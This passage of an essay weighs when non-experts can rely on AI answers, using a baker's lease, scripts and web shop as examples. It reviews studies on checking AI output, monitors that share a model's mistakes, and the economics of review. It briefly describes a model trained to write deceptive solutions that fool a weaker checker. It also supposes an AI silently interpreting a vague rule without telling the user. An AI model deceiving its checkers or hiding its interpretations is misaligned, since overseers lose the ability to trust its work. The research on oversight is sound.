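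Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this. "Courts usually read such clauses narrowly" gives a reason why the baker shouldn't pay for the roof, but she can't check that claim either.

Developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Using school mathematics problems, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to recognise correct solutions and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model accepted. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the small one, which gave the small model practice in catching them. As the models' training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the honest solutions but less accurate at judging the deceptive ones.

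The second result is a reason not to take a clear solution as a sign of a right one. According to Elasky and colleagues, this kind of training makes the reasoning more legible but doesn't directly optimise for true conclusions. The training would probably help someone who can follow a well-set-out calculation, but not the baker, who already finds the AI's advice about her lease easy to follow.

### What a program can check

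Ordinary software is good at comparing an answer with a document. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that helps an expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical equipment. Fixed rules compare the dates, numbers and identifiers in the AI's draft with the expert's notes, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. The system also measures how similar the draft's ordinary sentences are to the notes.

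The rules caught 83% of the false values the researchers planted. The similarity measure caught 72% of false statements but only 65% of missing ones, since an omission leaves nothing in the draft to compare. The table of results doesn't include false alarm rates.

The expert finished reports 30% faster in a small trial, even though his final review took twice as long. Someone with less experience might not have done that review as well. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't test whether the system makes people too trusting.

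The same kind of software could confirm that the rent, dates and names in an AI's summary match the baker's lease, but like the citation checkers, it couldn't check whether the AI has drawn the right conclusion from the lease.

Somebody has to decide which questions a program can settle, and AI is unreliable at this. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Rhodes asked four language models to sort rules of this kind.

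The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 73 rules for an AI system that handles credit, all four tended to overestimate what a program could check. Each labelled between 29% and 71% of the 24 rules that needed judgement as checkable by a program. On regulatory text, including the EU's AI Act, two models again tended to overestimate programs, and the other two tended to call for judgement when a program would be enough.

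One of the credit rules forbids the AI from recording a customer's consent unless the customer explicitly gave it. The AI fills in the consent field itself, so a program that checked the field would only confirm what the AI had written.

Suppose the baker asks an AI to write a program that checks her shift plans against employment rules. A rule that staff get eleven hours between shifts is easy to program. If another rule requires "reasonable" notice of changes, the AI may interpret that as 24 hours without telling her, and the program will approve plans that a tribunal would reject.

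Rhodes's set of credit rules is small and comes from a single system, and an AI assigned some of the reference labels. Several of the models are now old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added labelled 92% of the credit rules needing judgement as checkable by a program, a higher share than any of the original four models did.

### When the second AI repeats the mistake

Asking a second AI helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two AIs answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the baker accepts an answer only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same as with one AI.

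| Share of the first AI's mistakes that the second repeats | Questions on which they agree | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated mistakes) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The baker sees more agreement as the check gets worse, so she can't use the amount of agreement to tell how good the check is.

Rhodes found that a program could check about two-thirds of the rules in both the regulatory text and the credit set. When all four models agreed that a program could check a rule, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory text, where they were biased in opposite directions, and 83% of the time on the credit rules, where they were biased in the same direction.

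Rhodes also tried accepting a rule as checkable if a program's verdicts matched those of an AI judge. Rules with closer agreement weren't much more likely to really be checkable, presumably because the judge missed the same things the models did.

Two AIs are most likely to share a mistake when they learned it from the same material. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model learned an error in training, asking it several times will produce that error in every answer. A model from another company may have learned from many of the same web pages, and a common misconception about landlords would probably be on a lot of them.

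A second AI can also approve a mistake it wouldn't have made itself. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), older models answered 905 trivia questions and then marked one another's answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 68% of the wrong answers it marked on questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4 accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, but it also rejected 21% of the right ones.

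These models could produce the right answer but failed to use it when checking, which is almost the reverse of the double curse. Comparing the other model's answer with GPT-3.5's own would have caught nearly all those mistakes. Current models may be less prone to this, but asking a second AI the question without showing it the first answer at least prevents it from simply agreeing with that answer.

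### Testing the help on people who lack the skill

None of these experiments tested human judges who had all the relevant text and lacked only the skill to understand it. A study could do this by giving people without legal training a full lease, the facts of a dispute that a court has already decided, and an AI's answer, which would be wrong half the time. The researchers would randomly assign them to see the answer alone, the answer with a second AI's criticism, or a debate between two AIs. A fourth group would see the answer with criticism that had to include something they could check without legal knowledge, such as a clause the first AI had overlooked.

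In a parallel set of programming tasks, the critic could supply an input on which the program fails. If criticism helped novices catch a larger share of the errors in programs but not in leases, that would suggest that it helps mainly when it comes with a demonstration of the error.

The researchers should also record how often the critic alone is right. A novice who always accepts the critic's assessment will be right exactly as often as the critic, which can make her look like a much better judge than she is. If novices with a critic did no better than the critic alone, a developer could build the critic into the product and leave the novice out of the checking. If they did better, the novices would be improving on the critic by confirming real flaws and dismissing imaginary ones.

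Such a study would have to be fairly large. Each group would need to judge nearly 400 wrong answers to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, which is about the biggest improvement that Elasky and colleagues saw. If each person judged several answers, the group would need to judge more than 400 in total. Some trainee lawyers should judge the same leases. If a critic helped them but not the novices, that would mean even confirming a flaw in a legal answer requires some legal knowledge.

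## Which AI uses can go to novices

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI Snake Oil's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* that using it for education or health questions would be a bad idea, because "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". Their reason is close to a statement of the double curse, and the rules people have proposed for novices' use of AI differ mainly in how they deal with it.

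### What existing rules assume about the user

Kapoor and Narayanan made exceptions for three kinds of task where ChatGPT could help: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program; those where truth doesn't matter, such as writing fiction; and those where the training text contains reliable examples, such as translation. Someone who asks for help with a bug has to be able to run the program and see whether the bug has gone. Fiction requires only that nobody takes the story as fact. Most people who ask for a translation can't read one of the two languages, so they rely on the model's track record, as Goldman's novice relies on an expert's.

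The two authors thought beginners in particular could benefit from help with bugs, since a bug is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. They were less sure about having an AI write whole programs, because checking one might take longer than writing it by hand. They also doubted that people would soon use chatbots for learning or in place of a search engine, though both uses are now common.

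One reader replied that critics test ChatGPT on subjects they already know. On a question about Indonesian culture, or one written in Vietnamese, it would still earn its usual C, while most English speakers would fail or not understand the question. That is a good argument that the AI's answer is better than the novice's own. But a novice who would have failed can't tell which parts of a C answer are wrong, so whether she should use it depends on how much harm the errors could do her.

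In 2023, UNESCO included a flow chart by Aleksander Tiulkanov in a guide to ChatGPT for universities. Australian Catholic University's *AI basics* gives students a text version. According to the chart, ChatGPT is safe to use if it doesn't matter whether the output is true. If it does matter, only people who have the expertise to verify the output and are able and willing to take full responsibility for missed mistakes should use it.

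Under the chart's rule, the baker should not have let an AI write the program that renamed her photographs, because the names had to be right and she has no expertise in programming. Yet she could check the result in a few minutes because she knew her own pictures. The chart also permits some risky uses. The lawyers who cited made-up cases had the expertise and were responsible for their filings, so they met the chart's conditions for using AI, but they didn't verify every word and sentence as it requires.

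Purgathofer objected in a blog post that some output is neither true nor false. His example was a song ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave hated. He also asked whether taking full responsibility is possible. Accepting responsibility does little good if a novice can't cover the damage, and it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

Professional rules assume that the user is an expert. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) says that a tool designed for legal work, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding (JD Supra, *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*). The Mississippi Bar has since repeated the passage word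 for word in its Opinion 267.

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this advice is dangerous. A lawyer who has never seen her research tool invent a case may stop checking for invented cases, even though the tool's maker could have recently changed the model. The ABA's own opinion cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

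The article also criticises the ABA's example of a lawyer who has an AI summarise many contracts. Under the opinion, she may not need to review them all if she first tests the tool on some of them and finds the summaries accurate. But a small test can easily miss errors. A tool that gets one summary in twenty wrong would make no mistakes in a test on 20 contracts more than a third of the time. The baker couldn't run such a test, because it needs someone who can tell whether the summaries are right.

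Official advice to ordinary users remains general. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (April 2026) warns that its models may sometimes produce incorrect information and that people can misuse them by applying the output without care, but novices need to know what that care involves.

### Why people use answers that nobody has checked

Firms face the same problem on a larger scale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of having AI do a task as falling steadily as computing power grows. In this model, the cost of checking the result is an expert's pay, multiplied by how long it takes to learn whether the result was right and divided by the expert's experience.

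Errors in code can appear within milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Even if the review takes only an hour, the wait is expensive because the firm pays the expert to be accountable for the outcome in the meantime. More experienced experts check faster but also charge more. If someone with twice the experience checks twice as fast but charges three times the hourly rate, the check costs one and a half times as much.

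Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that AI can do cheaply but that cost more to check than the firm will spend. The firm uses the AI's work anyway, without having an expert check it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for experts in fields such as health care and finance, where the law makes failure expensive, and to skip them where failure does a little harm to each of many people.

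The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. Its formula also fits experts better than novices. As experience falls towards zero, the effort of checking rises without limit, so a person with no experience could never check anything. The baker is a counterexample, because she checked her photographs without knowing any programming.

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the net benefit of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Lawyers must not mislead a court, so the more they use AI, the more they have to check by hand. If advice takes five hours to write unaided, and an hour with AI plus four hours of checking, the lawyer has saved no time. The argument is strongest for legal research, where every citation needs checking, and weaker for a routine letter that an experienced lawyer can check by reading it once. Yuvaraj argues from lawyers'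 duties and does not measure how long checking takes.

The baker has less incentive than the lawyer to check the AI's advice, because the only thorough check is to hire a lawyer, which would cost her the whole fee she saved by using AI.

### Five questions

A rule about the user's expertise turns away people who have a good check, and it admits people who have one but don't use it. It works better to ask about the check itself:

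1. Is there a cheap check?
2. Does it cover what matters?
3. Can this person read its result?
4. Will she actually run it?
5. Can she undo a mistake before it does harm?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, a novice can go ahead. If the answer to any of the first four is no, she is relying on the AI's track record, and she should do that only if she can undo a mistake or the harm would be small. Otherwise, the job needs someone who can check it.

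A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Let *w* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *c* the catch rate of the check, *h* the harm that an undetected mistake does, and *k* the cost of running the check. Then

expected loss = *w* × (1 − *c*) × *h* + *k*

Without a check, the expected loss is *w* × *h*, so a check is worth running when *w* × *c* × *h* is more than *k*. The formula leaves out false alarms, where she spends time replacing a good answer.

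The baker could ask an AI for a spreadsheet formula to price her cakes. The figures that follow are invented. The formula has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one would lose her $300 in underpriced cakes before she noticed. Testing it on a few old orders whose prices she knows takes $5 worth of her time and catches 80% of mistakes. The check lowers her expected loss from $15 to $8, including her time.

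Now suppose the AI builds her a public web shop. It has a 20% chance of containing a serious security flaw, and such a flaw would do $8,000 of harm on average, counting flaws that nobody ever exploits. She would bear $2,000 of that, and the customers whose details leaked would bear the rest. Placing test orders takes $20 worth of her time and catches 5% of these flaws, while a developer charges $600 for a review and catches 80%.

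| What she does | Expected loss, counting everyone | Expected loss, counting only hers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,600 | $400 |
| Places test orders | $1,540 | $400 |
| Pays a developer | $920 | $680 |

The developer's review is clearly worth the fee when everyone's losses are counted, but the baker does better to skip it if she counts only her own. Catalini and colleagues describe this problem, and their remedy would work here. If the law made her compensate her customers in full, she would have to count all $8,000 as her own loss.

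A real novice doesn't know these numbers, least of all her own catch rate. She can instead assume that her check catches nothing and ask whether she could accept the result. For the cake prices she probably could, since the expected loss is still only $15. Expected loss is less helpful when a mistake could kill somebody. In that case it makes more sense to compare the AI with the safest easy alternative, which for a question about medicine is usually a pharmacist.

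### Eight everyday uses

The table applies the five questions to things the baker might ask an AI for. The last column shows whether each verdict rests on the studies of code, sources and advice or on reasoning alone.

| Use | Cheap check | Covers what matters | She can read the result | She will run it | Can undo in time | Verdict | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan for a poster | Reading it | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Until she prints it | Go ahead | Reasoning |
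| Private script, run on copies of files | Looking through the folder | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Yes | Go ahead | Reasoning |
| Spreadsheet formula for prices | Old orders | Ordinary orders | Yes | Probably once | Mostly | Go ahead after testing | Reasoning |
| Public web shop | Test orders | Not security | Partly | Yes | No | Pay a developer or use a ready-made service | Partly studies |
| Allergy notice in a language she can't read | Translating it back | Partly | Partly | Perhaps | No | Ask someone who speaks it | Reasoning |
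| Court case to cite in a dispute | Free database | Only whether it exists | Yes | Often not | Until she files it | Use it to find cases, not to argue from them | Studies |
| Dose of a child's medicine | Leaflet in the box | Usual doses | Yes | Perhaps | No | Follow the leaflet or ask a pharmacist | Partly studies |
| Meaning of a contract clause | None | No | No | No | Until she acts on it | Use it to prepare questions for a lawyer | Partly studies |

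The conclusions that a novice can use AI for a task are all based on reasoning. Nobody has measured how many mistakes people like the baker catch when they test a spreadsheet formula or a small script. But the main reason to let her go ahead is that a mistake would do little harm, so even a study finding that such people miss many mistakes would probably not change the conclusion.

More evidence supports the warnings, though much of it is indirect. The medical experiment with lay readers used an old model and general health questions, and the legal experiments didn't test whether the advice was accurate. The evidence on court cases is the firmest, because thousands of decisions show people citing cases they could easily have looked up.

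Changing a task can make it more suitable for a novice. If the baker uses an established shop service and has the AI write only the product descriptions, she no longer has to judge whether the site is secure. Working on copies of the photographs makes every mistake reversible. The leaflet needed to check the AI's dose already gives the dose, so asking the AI first adds nothing.

Translating the allergy notice back into English is a weaker check than it seems. If "may contain nuts" came out as "contains no nuts", the back-translation would probably reveal it. But the tool might translate an odd or ambiguous phrase back into good English, and the problem would go unnoticed until a customer read the translated notice.

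The verdicts also depend on the user. A pharmacist could use an AI's suggested dose as a starting point and immediately reject a bad one, and a neighbour who speaks the language could check the allergy notice in a minute.

### Letting an expert sign off

A novice can do most of the work with an AI and have an expert approve it. This gives her the expert's judgement and, if the expert is a professional, someone to claim compensation from if the work turns out to be wrong. It works only if the expert has time to check. In 2022, users flooded the programming forum Stack Overflow with ChatGPT answers, thousands of them wrong. The wrong answers looked right, so experts had to vet them before moderators could remove them, and the site banned ChatGPT answers within a week, according to AI Snake Oil.

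An AI can screen the work first. In the mathematics tests by Nie and colleagues, their screening system reduced the number of wrong solutions that would have reached a human reviewer by 46% on average, compared with having the same model vote on each solution. They also give a formula for the expert's workload. With *f* for the false alarm rate, the number of answers an expert reviews for each right one is

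1 + *w*(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

If 90% of solutions are wrong, as they might be on a hard research problem, an expert without a screen reads ten solutions for every right one. A screen that catches 58% of the wrong solutions and rejects 5% of the right ones reduces that to about five. If only 10% are wrong, the same screen reduces the expert's reading from 1.11 solutions to 1.05 for every right one, which is too small a saving to justify it. Most everyday AI answers are probably closer to the 10% case, so the expert would spend nearly all the time confirming answers that were already right.

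Catalini and colleagues think sampling is inevitable, because firms can keep buying more AI, while experts take time to train and have limited time to review. Suppose a shop's untrained staff send customers 1,000 AI-written replies, 20 of them wrong, and an expert then reads 100 picked at random. The expert should find about two of the mistakes and miss the other 18, and has a 12% chance of finding none. The shop can use the sample to estimate how often its replies are wrong and help decide whether to keep using the AI, but sampling removes few of the mistakes. It suits large numbers of similar answers whose mistakes a firm can correct later, so it doesn't help the baker, who has only one lease.

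Letting the novice choose what to send for review brings back the double curse, because the answers that worry her aren't necessarily the wrong ones. She could avoid this with a fixed rule, such as getting an expert's approval for anything that takes payments, stores customers' details or goes to a court. She can recognise those jobs without being able to judge the work.

### Whether novices learn to check

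Many of today's experts learned to check work by doing it as novices. If AI takes over the beginner's work, fewer people may become qualified to approve work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, a person's experience levels off at the hours of work and practice she puts in each year, divided by the share of her experience that she loses each year. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year and loses 10% of her experience levels off at 15,000 hours. If AI takes over 1,000 of those yearly hours, she levels off at 5,000 unless she makes up the difference with practice.

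They suggest that AI could provide the practice through realistic simulations. But they argue that if a program can simulate a task perfectly, AI can probably do that task, so simulations prepare people least well for the work they will still have to do.

They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI as evidence that the loop is already breaking. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. Fewer jobs for beginners would mean fewer places to learn, but employment figures can't show what beginners with jobs are learning.

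Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested that more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to do short tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half, picked at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

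The gap was widest on questions about debugging (working out why a program fails), which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them much of what the quiz covered.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to debug and check their code scored lowest, and those who had it write the code also did badly. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, did about as well as people who worked without it. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to use the assistant in these ways, and only a few people used it in each way. The programmers who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

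The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later. The participants could also already program and were novices only at this library. The baker may not care whether she learns any Python from renaming her photographs, but a trainee who will one day approve other people's code has more to lose if she doesn't learn. An employer could help her learn by having her attempt a task, or at least predict how the program will fail, before she sees the AI's version.
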